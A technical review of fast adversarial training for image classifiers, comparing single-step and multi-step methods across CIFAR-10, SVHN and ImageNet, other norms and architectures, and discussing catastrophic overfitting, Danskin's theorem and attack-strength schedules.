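The benchmark covers only the radius 8/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, RS-FGSM nearly matched PGD-10 up to 6/255 but trailed it by about five points at 8/255. At 16/255 with early stopping, the gap was more than eight points (22.24% against 30.65%).

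Even that comparison gives RS-FGSM an advantage, because PGD-10 does not need early stopping. PGD-10 networks reached 33.24% at the end of training, 11 points above the early-stopped RS-FGSM networks. GradAlign, which also trains to the end, trailed PGD-10 by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 points at 16/255, so preventing the collapse removes much, but not all, of the gap at large radii.

On SVHN, the gap is already wide at 8/255. These are accuracies under PGD-50-10 without early stopping, over five seeds:

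| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Free training | 43.16 ± 12.3% | 18.50 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 42.08 ± 0.25% | 24.04 ± 0.31% |
| PGD-2 | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 14.30 ± 13.34% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.02 ± 0.83% | 31.26 ± 0.24% |
| PGD-10 | 52.08 ± 0.49% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

On SVHN at 12/255, all five free-training networks ended up giving every image the most common label, which scores 18.50%. GradAlign stayed stable at both radii but finished 10 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 14 points behind at 12/255. With GradAlign preventing collapse, a second gradient step added seven points at 12/255. Without GradAlign, PGD-2 still collapsed in some runs.

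*Make Some Noise* reports the same pattern for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Clean accuracy was similar to PGD-10's, but the gap in robust accuracy grew with the radius. The paper suggests that a larger radius allows far more perturbations and that PGD searches them more thoroughly. FGSM's linear approximation also gets worse over longer distances, so a single gradient step finds a weaker perturbation even without catastrophic overfitting.

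The paper puts the computation for PGD-10 at ten times that for N-FGSM, but this figure covers only the attack. With the weight update included, the ratio is 5.5.

Clean accuracy also falls at larger radii, with both single-step and multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 81.00% to 58.46% with GradAlign and from 81.88% to 60.28% with PGD-10. The larger radius therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss, though Zhao and colleagues, in their work on error amplification, describe it as a problem of fast adversarial training.

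### ImageNet at 2, 4 and 6/255

After Wong and colleagues showed that RS-FGSM could train an ImageNet network in hours, two groups tested single-step methods there at three radii. Robust accuracies are under PGD-50-10:

| Study | Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Clean accuracy, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% | 51.5% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | RS-FGSM | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% | 36.6% |
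| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM with GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| *Make Some Noise* | FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% | 48.55% |
| *Make Some Noise* | RS-FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% | 47.67% |
| *Make Some Noise* | N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% | 47.70% |

At perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, no method collapsed, and the methods within each study differ by at most three points. Plain FGSM does as well as the other methods at these sizes, so adding noise or a penalty gains little.

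At 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed in the first study, while plain FGSM collapsed in the second. The random seed or the training set-ups may explain the disagreement. The set-ups clearly differed, since plain FGSM at 2/255 reached 61.7% clean accuracy in the first study and 54.72% in the second. The two results show that both methods can fail at 6/255, but not that either is safer.

The collapses also differed between the two studies. In the first, RS-FGSM failed after about three epochs and ended with a clean accuracy 15 points below plain FGSM's, possibly because the early failure disrupted the rest of training. In the second, the collapsed FGSM network had the highest clean accuracy of the three, as collapsed networks on CIFAR-10 usually do.

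Neither group trained a PGD network on ImageNet for comparison, so these experiments show which single-step methods are stable but not how much robustness they give up.

### Large-scale training with few attack steps

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct comparison on ImageNet. The project needed attacks that take little compute because it aimed to train networks with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Its method, AdvXL, uses a long pre-training stage with small images and a weak attack, followed by a short fine-tuning stage with full-size images and a stronger attack.

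They varied the number of attack steps in each stage with ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, which is a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Pre-training lasted 200 epochs on ImageNet at 112 by 112 pixels, and fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs at 224 by 224. Wang and colleagues tested the networks at 4/255 with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Steps in pre-training | Steps in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
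|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Extra steps in pre-training doubled the compute required, did not improve robustness, and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. In fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. The network trained with a single step in both stages therefore had a slightly different balance of robust and clean accuracy, but was not clearly worse.

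Fine-tuning mattered much more than the number of steps it used. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained network had only 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning with one step added 11.3 points, which must have come from the larger images and the additional training. Using three steps instead of one added another 1.9 points.

These results come from a 20-step PGD attack, which overstates the robustness of single-step networks in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Plain FGSM was also already stable on ImageNet at this radius, so the experiment does not test whether one-step pre-training would remain stable at 8/255.

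The compute saved on the attack was used to train larger networks on more data. With one attack step in pre-training and three in fine-tuning, robust accuracy under the same PGD attack rose from 53.0% for ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone to 68.2% for a much larger transformer. The larger network also trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images, and saw 5.12 billion samples in pre-training. In place of class labels, a frozen text encoder turned each caption into a target for the image network.

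The largest network, with about a billion parameters, used two attack steps in pre-training and three in fine-tuning. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. Over 99% of its training samples came from the pre-training stage, which used the weaker attack. Training took about 15 times as much compute as the earlier record. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have increased the compute by a further factor of about 20.

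Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, later reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. They credit this to synthetic images and larger networks. Their training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, so they changed their training strategy to limit it. At this scale, the choice of data and network has changed robust accuracy by far more than the two-point difference between training with one attack step and with three.

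### When single-step training is enough

The simplest single-step methods are good enough at small radii, up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN and ImageNet, at least with the short training schedules in these experiments. Longer training lowers the limit, as it did for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, single-step training can come close to PGD training, but it needs a more elaborate method such as LIET, averaged weights and regular checks with a multi-step attack. N-FGSM is simpler than LIET and about a third faster to train, but it is one to three points less robust than PGD training with averaged weights. On SVHN, even a stable single-step method was ten points less robust than PGD training at this radius, so results on CIFAR-10 don't reliably predict results on a new dataset.

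Tuning can also use up the time that single-step training saves. On CIFAR-10, three LIET runs take 7,815 seconds, longer than one run of averaged PGD training. Three N-FGSM runs take 5,823 seconds. A method whose penalty weight must be searched for on every new dataset, such as NuAT, can easily end up slower than PGD. Single-step training saves the most time when its settings are already known, or when the results of one search can be reused in many later runs.

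For radii well above 8/255, PGD training is worth the extra compute if robustness is the priority, because the best single-step methods lose several points even when they are stable. Where one attack step is nearly enough, adding steps only at the end of training takes less compute. In AdvXL, adding a second step during fine-tuning recovered 1.7 points of the 1.9-point gap between one step and three. Wang and colleagues put the compute for three-step fine-tuning at about 60% of that for pre-training. Based on the pass counts, the second step therefore adds about 12% to the total compute of a run that uses one step throughout.

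## Collapse under other attacks, norms and architectures

A second attack step makes collapse less likely, but PGD-2 training still collapsed in some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at larger radii. Training can also collapse with other low-compute attacks, or under constraints other than an L-infinity bound. Most explanations for collapse come from experiments with FGSM, so these other cases are a useful test of them.

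### Other cheap attacks

Free training can fail in a different way, by producing a model that gives every image the same label, as it did on SVHN at 12/255. Its results on SVHN at 8/255 vary widely across the five runs, which is consistent with one of them having failed this way.

On a large network, free training can be safer than RS-FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* trained two networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

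| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 42.95% | 0.00% |
| Free training | 36.00% | 41.19% |
| ATTA | 42.51% | 46.84% |
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 51.27% |

RS-FGSM worked on the small network but collapsed on the large one, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. Free training and ATTA both reuse earlier perturbations, so each training example reflects several gradients, although each step computes only one. Reusing perturbations offers limited protection, since FGSM-MEP also does this and collapses at a radius of 12/255.

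Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained networks with a single step of DeepFool, which sets the length of the step separately for each image. It moves every pixel just far enough to reach the nearest boundary of the linearised classifier, plus 2%. If the correct class leads a rival class by a score of f, and w is the gradient of that lead, each pixel moves by

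$$1.02\,\frac{f}{\|w\|_1}$$

in the direction that reduces the lead. In the three-pixel cat classifier, the score was 0.4 and the absolute weights add up to 12, so each pixel moves by 0.034, compared with 0.05 under FGSM.

On CIFAR-10, one-step DeepFool training was stable at 6/255 but collapsed at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a slower collapse than in FGSM training, which loses its robustness in about one epoch. With a random start, DeepFool training remained stable up to 16/255, but the networks were less robust than they could have been.

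The collapsed networks also differed. After an FGSM collapse, taking about 20% of the step does more damage than taking all of it. After the DeepFool collapse, the full step still did the most damage, but it had become too short to do much. The formula suggests that the steps shrank because the gradients had grown, since a larger gradient makes the boundary seem closer. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur without the pockets of error that Kim and colleagues found inside the FGSM step. In both collapses, though, the training attack had stopped producing difficult examples.

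### How stable is training under the L2 norm?

The L2 threat model limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's perturbation to at most ε. Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that collapse is common in L-infinity training and rare in L2 training. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, their single-step L-infinity training collapsed at 8/255, while L2 training at a radius of 32/255 stayed stable.

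However, the two radii are not comparable. An L2 perturbation of length 32/255, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by only 0.6 brightness levels. Plain FGSM would also be stable with steps that small.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) ran a better test, with single-step L2 training at the more usual radius of 0.5, and saw no collapse. But spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by only 2.3 levels, well below the five or six at which plain FGSM starts to fail. L2 training may therefore owe some of its stability to small radii. It can still collapse, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed by adding class patterns to the images.

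### A single-step attack for any norm

To study what happens between L2 and L-infinity, Mehouachi and Jabari derived a single-step attack for the general norm

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with p of at least 2. As p grows, this approaches the L-infinity norm. As with FGSM, the attack maximises the linearised loss, the sum of g_iδ_i, but now subject to ‖δ‖_p = ε. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the gradient of the objective must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint at the maximum:

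$$g_i \;\propto\; \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,|\delta_i|^{p-1}$$

So δ_i has the same sign as g_i, and its size is proportional to |g_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With q = p/(p − 1), that power equals q − 1. Scaling the result to length ε gives

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

At p = 2, the step points along the gradient. As p goes to infinity, the power goes to zero and every pixel moves by ε, which is FGSM. If one pixel's gradient is 16 times as large as another's, the first pixel moves 16 times as far at p = 2, twice as far at p = 5, and equally far under FGSM. A finite p therefore shrinks the moves of pixels with tiny gradients, while ZeroGrad eliminates those moves.

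Mehouachi and Jabari derive the formula by assuming that the loss is convex inside the allowed set, which is a weaker assumption than linearity. The maximum of the loss then lies on the surface of the set and satisfies the same equation, with the gradient taken at the perturbed image. Applying the formula repeatedly can find this maximum, and the single-step attack is the first iteration. GradAlign encourages the gradient to have the same direction at the clean and perturbed images, and if it does, the first iteration already finds the maximum.

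Training at ε = 8/255 with p fixed at a low value, such as 2 or 4, was stable but gave only 20 to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. High values gave more robustness at first and then collapsed. The limit for stable training was around p = 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, lower on CIFAR-100 and higher on SVHN.

Perturbation length could explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. For d pixel values, the greatest possible Euclidean length of the step is

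$$\varepsilon\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

which is ε√d for FGSM and shorter for any finite p. With 3,072 values, the longest step at p = 16 is as long as an FGSM step of 4.8/255, and at p = 32 it is as long as one of 6.2/255. Plain FGSM begins to collapse on CIFAR-10 between those two sizes. SVHN fits this account less well, because other single-step methods fail there at smaller radii than on CIFAR-10.

### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

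Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse occurs when a few pixels carry most of the gradient but the attack moves every pixel equally. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, adapted from a quantity that physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g)=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), the absolute values add up to 4 and the Euclidean length is 2, so the ratio is (4/2)² = 4. For (1, 0, 0, 0), both numbers are 1 and so is the ratio. The participation ratio thus estimates how many pixels effectively contribute to the gradient. It also determines the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM step:

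$$\cos\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

The cosine is 1 for the even gradient and 0.5 for the concentrated one. In an L-infinity run on CIFAR-10, the ratio dropped sharply as robustness collapsed, but the timing alone does not show which caused the other.

### Adapting the norm to each image

If concentrated gradients are the problem, the attack should use a lower p for images that have them. Mehouachi and Jabari proved that lowering p always brings the step closer to the gradient, or at least no further away. Their method chooses a p for each image that reduces the angle θ by roughly a fraction β:

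$$q=1+\frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta}-1\right),\qquad p=\frac{q}{q-1}$$

The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is distributed. Each gradient component's share ρ_i is its absolute value divided by the sum of all the absolute values. ΔH is the unweighted average of −log ρ_i minus the average weighted by the shares. The formula for q comes from a first-order approximation, so the resulting angle only approximately matches the target.

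For the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1), the participation ratio is 64/22 ≈ 2.9, so cos θ is 0.85 and θ is about 31 degrees. The entries' shares of their sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy gap of 0.35. With β = 0.1, q is 1.09 and p is about 12, so the pixel with gradient 4 moves 14% further than a pixel with gradient 1. With β = 0.01, p would be about 100 and the step would be almost the same as FGSM's.

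The method needs no additional gradient, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark protocol it took 1.02 times as long as FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46.77 ± 0.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM and 47.77% for N-FGSM, and none of the three seeds collapsed. On CIFAR-100, training with the same β of 0.04 collapsed late, and the best checkpoint scored 24.27%. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β there, so the method needs tuning for each dataset.

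The method's measured advantage at large radii depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the method beat N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD-50-10 (37.16% against 25.11%) but by only 3.4 points under AutoAttack (25.89% against 22.50%). The two sets of figures probably come from different runs, since RS-FGSM collapsed at 8/255 in only one of them. Still, the difference suggests that PGD overstates the method's advantage.

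On ImageNet at 6/255, adaptive p reached 19.79% under PGD-50-10, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM. The N-FGSM figure comes from *Make Some Noise*, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

A control experiment gives the most direct evidence for the new step. Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy start and an output penalty to their method, and all three CIFAR-10 runs were stable. When they replaced the new step with an ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed, and the other two scored 49.34%, close to the 49.62% average for adaptive p. The step therefore seems to improve stability more than peak robustness. However, lowering p also shortens the perturbation, and they did not test an FGSM step shortened to the same length.

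### L1 attacks

An L1 limit caps the total size of all the pixel changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. For a linear loss with no other constraint, the best step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, by the full limit. But each pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and a typical limit for CIFAR-10 is 12.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step under this constraint. The step pushes the pixel value with the largest gradient, in absolute value, to 0 or 1, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For the cat image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), with loss gradient (−1.6, 1.2, −2.0) and a budget of 1.2, the third value has the largest gradient and falls by 0.4 to zero. The first then falls by 0.6 to zero, and the second rises by the remaining 0.2. On random images, the expected number of changed values is typically more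 than twice the budget, so a budget of 12 changes a few dozen of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.

L1 adversarial training can collapse even with several attack steps. Croce and Hein saw this with standard multi-step PGD. They suspected the cause was that PGD's examples all change a similar number of pixels, so training covers only some of the perturbations available to an attacker. They left testing this explanation to others. Their attack starts by changing many pixels and gradually changes fewer. Ten-step training with it gave 60.3% accuracy under an L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network.

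Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar diagnosis. Existing attacks moved only the pixels with the largest gradients, so networks overfitted to sparse changes and stayed vulnerable to denser ones. Their single-step method, Fast-EG-l1, moves along the gradient itself, as an L2 attack does, and then projects the result back into an L1 ball. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12, it compared with other methods as follows:

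| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 36.29% | 0.76 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 |
| ATTA | 46.57% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 |
| Multi-step AutoPGD | 55.77% | 2.58 |

Fast-EG-l1's score depends on its training budget as well as its gradient direction. The method trains with twice the attacker's budget, and its accuracy fell to 38.15% when it trained with the same budget as the attacker.

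L1 steps align best with gradients concentrated in a few pixels, while L-infinity steps such as FGSM's align best with gradients spread evenly across pixels. For example, a step on one pixel has a cosine of 1 with the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) but only 0.5 with (1, 1, 1, 1). L2 steps may work well in both settings because they follow the gradient itself. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of collapse share a cause, and Mehouachi and Jabari leave norms below 2 to future work.

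### L0 attacks

Under an L0 limit, the attacker may change a fixed number of pixels by any amount. Zhong and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against attackers who could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy, but training with a one-step attack gave 0.0%.

The one-step attack failed because it chose the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues scaled down its perturbations to check whether smaller versions would fool the network. The network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly, 69.1% with perturbations at a fifth of their size, and 90.4% at full size. A strong attack on other pixels reduced accuracy to zero. Step length was therefore not the main problem, and remedies that target it, such as adaptive step sizes and ATTA, were ineffective or insufficient. GradAlign did not solve the problem either.

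The collapse also looked different during training. Clean accuracy swung up and down throughout, instead of robustness disappearing within a few batches. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a rough loss surface in weight space. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for two nearby sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Under their smoothness assumptions, the weight gradients of the adversarial loss can differ by at most

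$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+C$$

where A, B and C are constants. In an L0 attack, a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, so the middle term can stay large however close the weights are. This is only an upper bound, but direct measurements support it. Curvature with respect to the weights was higher in L0 training than under the other norms, even when the attacker could change just one pixel.

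Their remedy trains on soft labels, which spread some probability over other classes. It also adds the loss on clean images to the adversarial loss and uses N-FGSM's noise. It reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, compared with 65.5% in over five hours for the best 20-step method.

The theory does not fully explain which parts worked. Adding the clean loss reduces the middle term in the bound, but adding it alone did not prevent the collapse and gave only 2.6% accuracy. Soft labels leave that term unchanged, yet they prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 29.3%.

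More attack steps do not guarantee that training avoids collapse under L0 either. Training with a twenty-step attack also collapsed unless the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the network.

### Network architecture

The failure of RS-FGSM on the WideResNet shows that results on a small network may not carry over to a larger one. The dataset also matters. In the experiments in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Kim and colleagues' method of testing intermediate steps stayed robust on CIFAR-10 with both networks. On CIFAR-100, it scored only 1.09% under AutoAttack with the small network and 0.00% with the large one.

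Changing the network's structure can help. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) stabilised FGSM training by changing the data initialisation, network structure and optimisation. The structural changes include replacing ReLUs with smooth activation functions. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, noise changed the gradient's direction by switching ReLUs on, whereas smooth functions don't switch on abruptly.

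Smooth activations are not sufficient, as vision transformers show. These networks normally use a smooth activation function, and *SORA* describes them as less prone to collapse than convolutional networks. It trained a small vision transformer in three sets of experiments:

| Experiment, plain FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.04% | 25.41% | 25.39% | 21.91% |
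| Second | 23.01% | 11.37% | 11.31% | 8.28% |
| Third | 56.96% | 82.40% | 8.15% | 8.02% |

In the first two experiments, FGSM and PGD-10 reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, so the networks had not collapsed. But their clean accuracy was low, and a network that has learned little may have had little opportunity to overfit to the attack. The third experiment shows the usual signs of collapse even with N-FGSM, with 67.70% accuracy under FGSM but 7.47% under AutoAttack.

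*Blacksmith* (2023) also found that remedies designed for convolutional networks work poorly on vision transformers. Its method randomly uses FGSM or PGD-2 for each batch and saves time by computing the PGD-2 attack with only the first half of the network's layers. The paper reports that this method prevents the collapse, matches the robustness of PGD-2 training and beats N-FGSM.

### Certified training

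All these methods rely on an attack that can become ineffective. Certified training instead computes a guaranteed upper bound on the loss anywhere in the allowed set, which holds even when gradients are misleading. It often does this by passing a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. In the cat classifier, changing each pixel by up to 0.05 can change the score of 0.4 by at most 0.6, so the score must lie between −0.2 and 1.0.

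The bounds become loose in deeper networks. For example, if one layer copies an input between −1 and 1 and the next subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, but treating the copies as independent gives a range from −2 to 2. Training on loose bounds alone restricts the network too much and usually lowers its accuracy.

De Palma and colleagues, in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, therefore used a certified training method that combines such bounds with adversarial examples. With suitable tuning, it prevented catastrophic overfitting in single-step training and, in some settings, closed the gap to multi-step training. They also proposed a simpler method that penalizes loose bounds, which had similar effects and took much less time.

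## How strong the training attack has to be

Wong and colleagues concluded from the success of RS-FGSM that defenders need strong adversaries for testing but not for training. They left open when a rough solution to the inner maximisation is enough. The later collapses show that their conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Theory partly explains what those conditions are, and experiments that mix weak and strong attacks add some practical detail.

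### What Danskin's theorem requires

Each training update holds the adversarial example fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights too, so it isn't obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss. Write that loss as φ(θ), the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. Danskin's theorem says that if L varies smoothly with the weights and a single change δ* gives the maximum, then

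$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

In plain terms, training can ignore the movement of the worst perturbation, as long as it has found the worst one.

Suppose an attacker can make only two changes to an input, A and B. The loss is 1.0 under A and 0.6 under B, and raising one of the model's weights by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the first loss and subtracts 0.03 from the second. If the attack finds A, training lowers the weight. Lowering it by 0.05 brings the losses to 0.90 and 0.75, so the worst case improves. If the attack finds only B, training raises the weight. Raising it by 0.05 cuts the loss under B to 0.45, which looks like progress, but the loss under A rises to 1.10. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that this can happen when the attack's solution is far from optimal.

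Even an exact attack can mislead training if several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one of them still gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, which shares an author, Cevher, with that paper, gives a one-line version with the loss wδ, where w is the model's parameter and the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ ties, and choosing δ = 1 makes training lower w, which raises the worst-case loss.

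In that example, w = 0 is already the minimum, so no update could help. The problem can also occur away from a minimum. Suppose the losses under A and B are 1 + v + 3u and 1 + v − 3u, which are equal at u = v = 0. The gradient of the loss under A is 3 for u and 1 for v. Subtracting 0.01 times this gradient from the parameters lowers the loss under A to 0.90 but raises the loss under B to 1.08. Lowering v alone would have reduced both.

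Different perturbations often seem to reach nearly the same loss. In Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs, the final losses were tightly clustered, yet the perturbations were almost at right angles to one another. Because PGD finds only local maxima, they applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, but that justifies progress only against perturbations in that region.

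*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training works in practice even though Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their corrected update gained robustness faster than PGD training early on. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem is therefore a reason to want a strong attack, but it does not establish a minimum strength.

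### Lowering the loss by defeating the attack

The example with A and B took the attack's choice as given. In single-step training, the weights also determine which perturbation the attack finds. Suppose training could end at either of two networks:

| Network | Loss under A | Loss under B | FGSM picks | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
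| Misleading gradient | 3.0 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Training with an exact attack would favour the robust network, because its loss of 0.5 is lower than the other network's 3.0. FGSM training favours the other network, whose loss under that attack is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the robust one. Tramèr and colleagues argued that any flexible enough family of networks contains both robust and misleading minima. They compared the misleading minima to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

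They also measured the effect on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network by comparing the losses reached by single-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 test images. The single-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss for an ordinary network and 7% for the network trained on single-step examples. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss around the images had not simply become flat.

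The examples had become weaker, which is different from the network learning to resist a fixed set of hard examples. When Tramèr and colleagues tried them on a separate, undefended network, it misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples made on an ordinary network of the same design.

The existence of a second minimum does not explain how training reaches it. FGSM uses only the signs of the image gradient, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the perturbation unchanged. The weight gradient therefore contains no information about how to weaken the attack. Something else, such as growing curvature or drift in the weights, has to bring the network to a point where FGSM fails. The training loss is low there, so later updates do little to move the network away.

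### Measuring how well the attack has done

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem. At an adversarial example x′ with image gradient g, it is

$$c(x')=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle z-x',\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is how much more loss the attack could gain inside the box, according to a linear approximation at x′. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, an attack has raised two pixels by 8 levels each, and the gradient at x′ is 0.03 per level for the first pixel and −0.01 for the second. FOSC is then 8 × 0.04 − (0.24 − 0.08) = 0.16. Under the linear approximation, the attack would gain this amount by moving the second pixel from +8 to −8.

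Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and sorted the adversarial test images into 20 groups by their first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Images with lower FOSC were stronger attacks, with accuracy falling and loss rising roughly linearly as FOSC approached zero. FOSC also revealed differences between training runs whose loss distributions were almost identical. Among networks trained with 20-step PGD at different step sizes, the most robust used steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and their FOSC values were the most concentrated near zero. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, made little difference to robustness.

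However, FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including on a flat stretch of the loss far below the maximum. It is also zero at a poor local maximum. A low value therefore can't rule out gradient masking.

### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

In ordinary PGD training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang, Ma and colleagues took this to mean that the network was overfitting to strong examples too early. FOSC may have been low simply because it shrinks with the gradient and the loss is closer to linear early in training. But they also tested the idea directly by training with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and based on the pass counts, this schedule also uses about 14% less computation.

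Their full method lowers a FOSC threshold steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs, and stops PGD on each image once its FOSC falls below the threshold. On the 8-layer network, this raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40% and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. On a wide residual network, accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.70%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under an attack with a different loss function, the lead was smaller, at 47.27% to 46.8%. The benefit also tended to disappear at a radius of 2/255, where the inner problem is easier.

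The convergence proof for this method assumes that the loss is strongly concave inside the box, which would give each image a single worst perturbation. But Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima, with lower loss on the line between them. The case for using weak attacks early in training therefore depends on the experiments.

Li and colleagues used weak attacks for much longer. They added the brief PGD repairs from their recovery experiment to RS-FGSM, checking every 20 batches and starting a repair after a drop of more than 10 points. This made a long training schedule possible. A second version uses this method at a radius of 4/255 for 70 epochs and then switches to PGD-10 at 8/255, with early stopping at epoch 78. These are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network:

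| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, 30 epochs | 46.14% | 12.35 |
| RS-FGSM with PGD when needed | 48.43% | 28.32 |
| The same as a warm-up, then PGD-10 | 53.09% | 40.73 |
| PGD-10 throughout | 51.74% | 166.45 |

Using PGD only for repairs left the network 3.3 points behind full PGD training. Ending with fewer than ten epochs of PGD put it ahead, in a quarter of the time. The smaller initial radius explains some of the lead, since PGD training with the same change of radius reached 52.14%. On a larger network, the warm-up method scored 55.13% in 238 minutes, compared with 54.10% in 998 minutes for PGD training.

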